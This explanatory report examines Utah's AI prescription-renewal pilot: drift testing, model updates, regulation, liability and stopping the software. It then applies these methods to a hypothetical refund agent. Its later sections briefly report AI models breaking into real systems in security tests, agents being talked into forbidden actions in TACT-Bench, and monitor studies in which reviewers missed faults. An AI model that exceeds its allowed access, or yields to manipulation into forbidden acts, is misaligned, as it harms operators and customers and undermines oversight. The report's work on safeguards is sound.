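A simple drift test compares this month's patients with those in the original trial, for example by checking whether they are older, take more drugs or leave more questions unanswered. A second test checks whether the software's decisions have changed. Suppose a service decides 250 cases a month and normally escalates 28% of them, or 70. With only chance variation, the monthly count would be between about 56 and 84 in 19 months out of 20. A drop to 45 would be a clear warning. A lasting fall to 25%, or about 62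 escalations a month, could go unnoticed for a long time because that count is within the normal range.

These tests take little work because nobody has to establish the right answer in each case. For the same reason, they can't show whether a change is good or bad. Escalations might fall because the software has started to miss danger signs or because the new patients are healthier, and a physician would have to read some of the cases to find out which.

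Utah could already run such tests on the monthly figures it receives. Its slides for the medical board mention "model drift assessment" only as part of one possible approach to long-term regulation.

### When the software changes

An update can make earlier evidence obsolete. Suppose a company replaces its language model after 200 of the 250 supervised cases. Only the last 50 cases test the version that will work unsupervised, so even a perfect record in them can't rule out an error rate of about 6%. At the Utah pilot's pace of fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, a company that updated its model monthly could never show that its error rate was much below 4%.

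Freezing the software for the whole trial would solve the problem, but it would delay fixes for known faults. A company that rents its model from a larger developer may not be able to freeze it, because developers retire old versions.

The FDA's answer for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A company submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance asks for three parts:

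- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data it will use and the results that count as a pass
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and how the company will control those risks

If an update fails the test, the company can't release it under the plan. Such a plan works well for a change the company can describe precisely, such as retraining an eye-screening program to accept pictures from a second camera. It probably works less well for a new language model, because replacing the model can change how the software asks questions, interprets answers and decides when to escalate, all at once.

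Testing a new language model on old cases is also hard. Engineers can run an updated X-ray program on stored films and compare the results, but an updated refill chatbot might ask a question that its predecessor didn't, and the stored conversation won't contain the patient's answer. The company could use simulated patients to catch obvious failures, but only new supervised cases would show how the updated version handles real patients.

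Utah could add a similar plan to Doctronic's contract. It would require the company to give notice of every update, test on a fixed set of simulated patients, and return to advance review for a set number of real renewals after any change of model. At the current volume, it would take almost four months to reach 250 renewals.

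## Who authorises the delegation, and who answers for a wrong decision?

In the US, the federal government regulates medical products and the states regulate the people who practise medicine. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device that diagnoses or treats disease. A state decides who may prescribe drugs, and can discipline those who do. This division works well enough for an insulin pump, because the FDA authorises the pump and a state-licensed doctor prescribes it for a particular patient.

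Software that renews prescriptions is a product that affects treatment, like a device, but it also does something the law reserves for licensed people. According to Perrone, Doctronic's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, while some experts think it now falls under the FDA's authority.

Neither regulator can settle the matter alone. The FDA can't license a prescriber, and Utah can't waive federal law.

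Federal misbranding law also requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises the concern that Gerke and colleagues raised about this law. A pharmacy that dispenses a prescription drug without a valid prescription breaks it, so pharmacists carry some of the legal risk. Utah's promise not to enforce its own licensing rules does little to address the federal requirement.

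### What the FDA has done

The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software covers only programs that advise health professionals. It relaxed an earlier position on software that offers a single recommendation, but the change doesn't apply to a program that sends a prescription to a pharmacy before any clinician has seen it.

In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. In August the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

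The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA framework's central idea as rating a device on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Doctronic's service would be hard to rate this way. Its independence increases from one phase to the next, and wrongly renewing a blood thinner can do far more harm than wrongly renewing an allergy tablet, so a single rating for the service would be too strict for some drugs or too lax for others.

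The Chamber supports the two-part rating but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Whether Doctronic's software meets it is exactly what is in dispute. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

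### Bills, a research programme and state restrictions

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorised its use and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the software. Utah's permission alone would therefore not be enough. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

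In January 2026, ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, announced ADVOCATE, a programme to support the development of AI agents that help manage heart disease around the clock and a separate agent to supervise them. The programme aims for FDA authorisation under the rules for medical devices. Managing heart disease is a much broader and riskier task than renewing a prescription, so the programme could test whether the FDA can evaluate an agent that does it.

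Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. A state licence might answer the misbranding objection better than Utah's promise does, but a court would still have to accept that software can be a "practitioner".

Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that limit the use of AI in mental health care, and Doctronic's general chatbot does not answer mental health questions from residents of either state. Texas has set up an AI sandbox but also requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis to review what the software produces. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) suggests that disputes like the one between Utah's medical board and its AI office could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

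In the UK and the EU, software that makes treatment decisions is generally a medical device, and only qualified professionals may prescribe, so a service like Doctronic's would probably need a change in the law. A new EU directive makes companies liable, without proof of negligence, for harm from defective software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. The UK's older product liability law does not make clear whether software counts as a product.

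### Who is responsible for one wrong renewal?

Suppose Doctronic's software renews lisinopril for the woman whose clinic hasn't yet told her about her high potassium. No physician reviews the renewal first, and she ends up in hospital.

When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can turn to a named clinician with a licence, a medical board and a malpractice insurer, Jaiswal and colleagues write in a JAMA Internal Medicine analysis summarised by Nonalgorithmic. They say automated renewal spreads responsibility across five parties.

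| Party | Why it might be responsible | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | It built and runs the software | Utah won't pursue it for unlicensed prescribing if it kept to the agreement |
| Named physician | The prescription is in the physician's name | Utah won't discipline a physician merely for being named |
| State of Utah | It allowed the service | Doctronic agreed to cover claims against the AI office and the licensing division |
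| Pharmacist | The pharmacist dispensed the drug and could have questioned it | The pharmacist couldn't see the potassium result |
| Patient | She answered the software's questions | She didn't know the result either |

In this case, the clinic that failed to reach her may be easier to sue than any of the five.

The November 2026 version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* treats every Utah renewal as the practice of medicine by the named physician, even if that physician never looked at it. If an unreviewed renewal is wrong, the patient could therefore sue the physician, who had no chance to prevent the mistake, though the state would not discipline the physician for it. Naming a physician may also help Doctronic argue that a licensed practitioner issued the prescription.

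Utah's agreement suspends enforcement only for Doctronic and providers who work for it, so a pharmacist who dispensed a plainly unsafe renewal could still face discipline.

The agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy preserves an injured patient's right to seek compensation, but it may make her case harder to prove. The agreement lifts the usual telehealth duty to create, keep and provide a medical record for each patient. Doctronic must log every decision, but the agreement gives the patient no right to see the log. Privacy law still applies and may give her a way to request it. Without the log, she would struggle to show what the software asked and how she answered.

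Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in comments summarised by Stanford Law School, that the courts haven't settled whether the company carries the responsibility a doctor would, mostly because nobody has brought the question before them.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains the learned intermediary doctrine, an existing rule that might matter here. Under the doctrine, a drug or device maker meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor. This may still protect a company whose software advises a doctor, but it fits autonomous renewal poorly because no doctor applies the warning to the patient's case before the prescription goes out.

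### Did Doctronic change its terms?

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to several parts of Doctronic's terms of service. Doctronic had changed the three main ones within about seven weeks, as a 27 June copy of its *Terms of Service* shows.

| What the state wanted | What Doctronic did |
|---|---|
| Delete the claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Deleted it |
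| Stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals | Recognised one with the named physician |
| Lift the cap on damages, the greater of $200 or six months' fees, for renewals | Replaced it with the limits of the company's insurance |

The third change only partly meets the state's demand. The new cap is almost certainly much higher than $200, but the terms don't give the amount. If all claimants share one annual limit, a single fault that harmed many patients could exhaust it.

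Jaiswal and colleagues reported that the terms deny a doctor–patient relationship. That was out of date for Utah renewals when their article appeared on 31 August, and Nonalgorithmic repeated the claim in November.

The objection to compulsory arbitration still holds. Most patients with a claim must take it to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and they can't join a class action. They can opt out by post within 30 days of first registering or accepting the terms. But the shortest renewal lasts 30 days, so a patient whose kidneys slowly worsen would learn of the harm after the deadline. Arbitration also means fewer cases will reach the courts that might settle who is liable.

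Under another clause, Doctronic asks patients to cover its losses from a faulty renewal only if the claim arises because they knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information. The woman on lisinopril didn't know about her potassium, so the clause shouldn't affect her. Someone who hid a diagnosis to get a refill might have to pay.

### The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability

The company behind IDx-DR accepted liability for its software's diagnoses, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, has argued for this as a general rule. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises his argument that the maker of autonomous software should be liable for harm if the clinic used the software properly and within its label. The clinic remains responsible for proper use, and the clinician remains liable when software only advises.

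Under that rule, the indications for use also set the limits of the company's liability. If a clinic photographs a patient's eyes with the wrong camera, it takes on the risk. The company therefore has a good reason to define the indications precisely, but also a reason to make them so narrow that ordinary clinics often use the software outside them.

Accepting liability can hardly mean paying for every missed case, since the software missed about one in eight people with the disease in its main trial. A patient would probably have to show that the software performed worse than it should have. The commitment was also less risky for IDx than it would be for a company whose software renews prescriptions for blood thinners, because retinal disease usually progresses slowly.

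### Does liability lead to tighter limits?

The argument for liability is that a company will take more care if it pays for its mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 blood-thinner renewals causes a serious bleed that better limits would have prevented, and the patient's losses come to $500,000. The expected cost is then $50 per renewal, compared with Doctronic's fee of $4, as reported by Nonalgorithmic.

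With damages capped at $200, the company's expected cost would be two cents per renewal, so it would make money by keeping the drug on its list. If it had to pay damages in full, it would lose money and have to drop the drug, require recent blood tests or use more physicians. Doctronic's 2025 proposal priced a video visit with a physician at $39. At that price, requiring a visit before every renewal would pay for itself if the visits prevented about four in five of the bleeds.

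The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that injured patients will claim compensation. Many won't connect the harm with a renewal, and others won't be able to prove the connection. If one in ten recovers their losses, the expected cost falls from $50 to $5, barely more than the fee.

Liability also falls more heavily on wrong renewals than on wrong refusals. A patient who bleeds after the software renews her blood thinner may sue, but one who has a stroke after it refuses to renew the drug probably won't. The company therefore has a reason to refuse too many people, including those who have no other easy way to get the drug.

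A company might also respond by adding a clinician's signature instead of tightening the software's limits. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible when AI only advises. A hurried reviewer could then take on the company's liability without making patients much safer. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible. These groups have an interest in that outcome, but they are right that developers are better placed to test the software.

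A company can pay damages only if it has the money, and Babylon's collapse showed how quickly a well-known health technology company can disappear. Insurance helps, and Doctronic tells patients in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that the service carries malpractice cover. But the signed agreement doesn't require a minimum amount of cover. An insurer could press for tighter limits by charging more to cover blood thinners, but it would largely be guessing at the price because there have been so few claims.

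Liability is therefore useful alongside limits set in advance, but it is a poor substitute for them. It works best for sudden, obvious injuries and worst for the slow harm that Utah's medical board feared.

### Who can stop the software?

| Software | Who can stop it for one patient | Who can narrow or end its wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic renewals | The patient or pharmacist, by asking for a physician | Utah's AI office or the company |
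| Insulin pump | The user, by switching off automatic dosing | The maker or the FDA |
| Implanted defibrillator | A clinician, by reprogramming it or using a magnet | The maker or the FDA |
| IDx-DR | The clinic, by referring the patient to a specialist | The maker or the FDA |
| DERM | The hospital, by having a dermatologist review the case | The hospital trust, or NICE by withdrawing its guidance |

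The people closest to the patient can usually act fastest. A pump user can turn off automatic dosing in seconds. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device that is likely to cause serious harm, but companies start most recalls themselves, and reaching every device takes time.

On paper, Utah has unusually strong power to end its agreement with Doctronic, which loses its legal protection as soon as the Utah Office of AI Policy notifies it that the agreement is over. The office can't grant an agreement without the agency that regulates the industry, but it can end this one alone. The licensing division also signed the agreement but has no separate right under it to end it, and the medical board can only advise.

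If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can also ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan isn't good enough. The contract sets no fines, so the main penalty is the loss of protection.

Removing drugs from the service has taken weeks. The office proposed removing flecainide on 6 May 2026, and by 6 July Perrone had reported that several drugs were off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. That pace is reasonable for a precaution while physicians are approving every renewal, but it would be too slow if patients were already being harmed.

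Ending the agreement wouldn't undo earlier renewals. Some prescriptions would be waiting at pharmacies, and some patients would have up to 90 days of pills at home. The contract requires a final report, covering any harm and lawsuits, within 30 days of the end date, but it has no procedure for tracing patients who may have received an unsafe renewal.

The agreement also has an end date, which FDA authorisations normally lack. Its first 12 months ended in October 2026. Doctronic's terms still described it as in force in November, so the state has presumably used the contract's one extension, which can't run beyond October 2027. To continue after that, Doctronic will need a new agreement or a change in the law.

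## How can these methods set limits for an AI agent outside medicine?

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and wants an AI agent to pay the simple ones. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, here by looking up orders and sending payments. A wrong refund rarely hurts anyone, but the shop faces the same questions Utah did about which cases the software may decide, what it must know before deciding, and when a person takes over.

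### Eight limits for a refund agent

The shop is imaginary, but a real one could do the same calculations with its own figures. A serious error here means a payment that the shop's policy forbids.

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Eligible cases | Goods bought on the shop's own site in the past 60 days, with no earlier refund on the order |
| Maximum amount | $100 per customer in any 30 days |
| Records it must see | The order, the original payment, the customer's earlier refunds and the warehouse's scan of the returned parcel |
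| Barred actions | Refusing a request, paying into a different account, changing customer details, promising anything outside the policy |
| Reasons to escalate | A missing or conflicting record, a mention of injury or legal action, or a request for a person |
| Supervised stage | 600 proposed refunds, spread over a month, with no serious error |
| Later sampling | 10 payments a day, chosen at random |
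| Suspension | Five serious errors in a month's sample, $12,000 paid in one day, or a single payment that breaks a fixed limit |

Suppose that under these rules the agent pays 6,000 refunds a month, or 200 a day, averaging $40 each. Staff handle the other 4,000 requests.

The agent can approve a refund but never refuse one, much as ChestLink finalizes reports only for normal X-rays. If the agent wrongly refused a refund, the customer might shop elsewhere, and the shop would never learn of the mistake.

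The most an agent should refund without a human check depends on what the check costs. If a member of staff earns $30 an hour and takes five minutes per request, a check costs $2.50. With an error rate of 0.5%, an unchecked refund of $500 loses $2.50 on average, so a check is worth its cost only for refunds above $500. But dishonest customers will ask for as much as the agent can give. If one in 40 requests near the limit is a successful fraud, the break-even amount falls to $100. The limit applies to each customer's total, so nobody can get round it by splitting a claim.

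The ban on promises matters because *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that existing law binds companies to what their customer-service chatbots promise. An agent that can't pay more than $100 could still cost the shop more than that by promising a customer a larger amount.

### Where do the 600 cases come from?

During the supervised stage, staff decide every request as before, and the agent only records what it would have done. The NHS hospitals tested their X-ray software in the same way. A senior reviewer then checks 600 of the refunds the agent would have paid. If none is a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is, by the rule of three, at most 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

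The agent would produce 600 such refunds in three days, but those days might not include a weekend or a sale. Checking 20 a day for a month takes no more work and covers more kinds of request. For some of the 600, the warehouse should also open the parcel, because the scan shows that it came back but not what is inside.

A test that allows no errors will often fail a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the shop's limit, would still make at least one serious error in 600 cases about 45% of the time. If the shop instead tested 950 cases and allowed one serious error, it would have the same 95% confidence, and the good agent would pass about three times in four. The shop has to choose between the two tests beforehand. If it moves to the longer test only after the agent fails the shorter one, a bad agent gets two chances to pass.

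### What should the later checks look at?

Ten checks a day makes 300 a month, or 5% of payments. If the agent's error rate is exactly 0.5%, a month's sample will contain five or more serious errors only about one month in 50, so false alarms will be rare. If the rate rises to 2%, there is a 72% chance of finding at least five in the first month, and a 92% chance of doing so in at least one of the first two months.

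Reviewers need to see each step the agent took. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and planted faults in correct runs, such as paying the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. The final message to the customer often stayed the same. For four such types of fault, a small language model that reviewed only the request and that message flagged 34% to 76% of cases, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

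However, the step-by-step reviewer was poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi also planted invented promises in some replies, using four different sentences. The model always caught one sentence but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. The shop's reviewers should therefore check the log and the reply separately. A larger model might do better at both. Real agents also make messier mistakes than the planted ones.

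Sampling is too slow to stop a trick that spreads online overnight, so the shop also needs a daily limit. The agent normally pays out about $8,000 a day, so stopping it at $12,000 would limit the extra loss on an ordinary day to about $4,000. The shop would have to raise the limit after Christmas, when many people return things.

A single payment above $100 per customer, or into the wrong account, should also stop the agent. The payment system is supposed to make both impossible, so one such payment means its controls have failed. Once the agent stops, staff have to handle 200 more requests a day, which is about 17 hours of work. The shop therefore needs two or three people who can step in, although refunds, unlike insulin doses, can wait a few days if necessary.

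### Should someone check before or after the agent acts?

How these methods can set limits for an AI agent depends on how fast harm appears, whether anyone can undo it and whether anyone would notice it. The table applies these questions to four decisions at the shop and two in medicine.

| Decision | When a mistake does harm | Can someone undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
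| Pay a $40 refund | At once | Sometimes, and the shop can bear the loss | Usually, when the warehouse unpacks the parcel | A sample afterwards |
| Refuse a refund | At once | Yes, if the customer complains | Often not | A person decides first |
| Delete a customer's account | At once | Only from a backup | Yes, at the next login | A person approves first |
| Dismiss a fraud warning | Over days or weeks | Rarely | Often not | A person approves first |
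| Renew a blood thinner | Over days or months | Not after a serious bleed | Not always as a result of the renewal | Current test results or a physician first |
| Give a correction dose of insulin | Within hours | Only by eating sugar | Yes, if the sensor is right | Dose limits set in advance |

A later check can prevent harm only if it happens before the harm does. If the harm has happened and can't be undone, the check protects only future customers. If nobody would notice a mistake, the shop will get no complaints to investigate, so it has to find mistakes by sampling or put a person in charge of the decision.

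*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses similar criteria to cap how far a company may automate an action. The criteria are how severe an error would be, whether someone can reverse it, how little time there is to decide, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. The paper ranks reversibility first. The refusal in the table is a counterexample to that ranking, because a shop can easily reverse a wrong refusal but won't if it never finds out about it.

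When a decision must be made faster than a person can review it, the framework rules out having a person approve each action. The company must then either let the software act within limits or not automate the task. This applies to insulin pumps but not to refunds, which can wait for a review.

A company can also redesign an action to make it easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approves it. Holding a payment for 24 hours before the money leaves would make it recoverable, which a manager's signature would not. If one of the day's ten checks exposed a fault, staff could search the other 190 waiting payments for the same problem and cancel those affected. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, but the delay would turn an irreversible action into something like Level II in the American Medical Association's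 scheme, where a clinician has a chance to cancel.

### How does an agent differ from a medical device?

IDx-DR can give one of three results. An agent that uses one of five tools at each of ten steps could follow nearly 10 million different sequences (5¹⁰), not counting what it writes at each step. Most of those sequences make no sense and will never occur, but testing the agent on 600 ordinary cases can't show what it would do in an unusual one.

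The shop can make the agent more like a device by taking away tools it doesn't need, such as a web browser or general access to the customer database. The agent only needs to read four kinds of record, send a payment, write to the customer and pass a case to staff. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends that companies write down why a task needs an agent before they choose a design, and give the software no more autonomy than the task requires. For the simplest refunds, a few lines of ordinary code might be enough.

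Agents may also change more often than devices, but the shop can handle this better than Utah could. These methods suit a high volume of low-stakes decisions, and after a new model arrives, the shop can check another 600 proposed refunds in as little as three days. Doctronic's software completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months.

Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for the analogy. The rule of three treats errors as chance events, like a rare rhythm that a defibrillator misreads. But someone who discovers that a certain story gets money out of the agent will repeat it and may tell others. A flaw that affects one honest request in 10,000 could then affect hundreds of dishonest ones in a week, so 600 clean cases with honest customers are weak evidence of how the agent will handle dishonest ones.

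*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated shop, where software playing customers tried to talk them into actions that the shop's written policy forbade. Three leading models from mid-2026 failed in 28% to 36% of cases. Those failures include cases where the agent resisted but then didn't provide the help that the policy allowed, so agents took forbidden actions less often than these figures suggest. Fixed checks in code reduced the failure rate only to between 27% and 29%, partly because such checks can miss violations that show up only in the conversation.

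Code enforces rules much better than instructions do when a computer can test the rules against its records. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two leading models of the time on simulated shop and airline tasks. The models complied with the rules 77% and 84% of the time when the rules were only in their instructions, and 100% when code blocked every action that would have broken one. They also completed slightly more tasks with the code in place. The shop can therefore rely on code to keep refunds under $100 and send them to the right account, but not to recognise a false story. The low maximum limits how much someone can gain by telling one.

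Telling an agent its limits also doesn't replace restricting its access. In four incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models in security tests had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into real systems. The shop should set its limits in the payment system, where the agent can't change them. Fortune (2026) describes a similar approach for shopping agents, in which the retailer checks each purchase against a signed record of what the customer authorised. A ban on buying then holds even if the agent has wider access to the account.

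### Published levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for undersea vehicles and the later levels for self-driving cars. It adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role.

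| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for listed actions |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

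The refund agent is closest to Level 4, which Feng and colleagues consider suitable for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They warn that approvers may lose interest and sign without reading. But they define the user as whoever makes the request, which doesn't fit here because the customer requests the refund and shouldn't approve it. In Utah, too, the patient makes the request and a physician supervises. The levels work best for an assistant whose user is also its supervisor. They also don't measure risk, since a Level 4 agent could refund $20 or renew blood thinners.

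Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and setting. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. This arrangement resembles an FDA authorisation and is stricter than Doctronic's original contract, which required no new test after an update. Evaluators would find the right level by running the agent alone first, then adding human help until it met a target. Nobody has yet shown that such certificates would prevent harm.

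Other schemes number their levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. In one, "consultant" is the AI's role at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues use the same word for the user's role at Level 3. A contract that permitted "Level 3 autonomy" without naming the scheme would therefore be unclear.

Some newer schemes also consider the task and the agent's record. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what its operator allows. In one example, an agent can act on its own, but its operator restricts it to analysis and advice about industrial equipment. The operator does this because nobody can independently check the agent's conclusions, and a part of the wrong size can't be replaced once it is down a well.

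*HAIF* (2026) comes closest to staged release. It sets an agent's tier by how structured and checkable the task is, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done that type of task before. If refunds count as structured and easy to check, and errors in them as moderately serious, an unproven agent would start with a pilot at Tier 1, then move to Tier 2 once its record was "established" and Tier 3 once it was "mature". General ability doesn't count towards promotion. The shop would still need to decide how many clean cases make a record "established", and the 600-case test is one way to do that.

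Governments and researchers have taken up similar ideas. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can use and to decide when a person must approve its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

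### Are medical-style limits too slow for ordinary software?

Many developers would find a month of supervised cases excessive for an agent that edits code or sorts email. People can test code before they use it and restore the old version if it fails. Constant requests for approval also do harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" by reflex.

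Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how people supervise agents. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that a legal duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

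The data show how people supervise agents but not whether they catch more mistakes that way. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if regulators require fewer approvals. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check and that checking work in medicine, law or finance may take considerable effort.

Its argument against approving every step is strong, but the medical cases rarely depended on step-by-step approval either. A nurse with a standing order vaccinates people under a rule that a doctor approved once. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes the same for agents, which would act freely within approved limits, ask in borderline cases, and escalate or stop outside the limits. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a version for single tasks, in which the user approves the whole plan before the agent starts.

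Companies could also require human approval only for actions that can't be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person who approved only those would have far less to read and might pay more attention. However, a language model classified the actions, and half of them came from software engineering. An agent that sends payments or emails customers would take a higher share of irreversible actions.

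The refund agent's limits preserve most of its savings, unlike the limits on Sedasys, which removed much of its savings. Staff no longer spend 500 hours a month on 6,000 simple refunds. If each sampled check takes ten minutes, the 300 checks take 50 hours, leaving 450 hours worth $13,500. An error rate of 0.5% would cost about $1,200 in wrong refunds.

A small shop with 100 simple refunds a month would have more reason to complain, because it would need six months to collect 600 cases. But if its refunds average $20, it could tolerate an error rate of 5%. Errors would then cost an average of $1 per refund, less than the $2.50 for a human check. The shop would need only 60 cases without an error to support that limit, which it could collect in less than three weeks.
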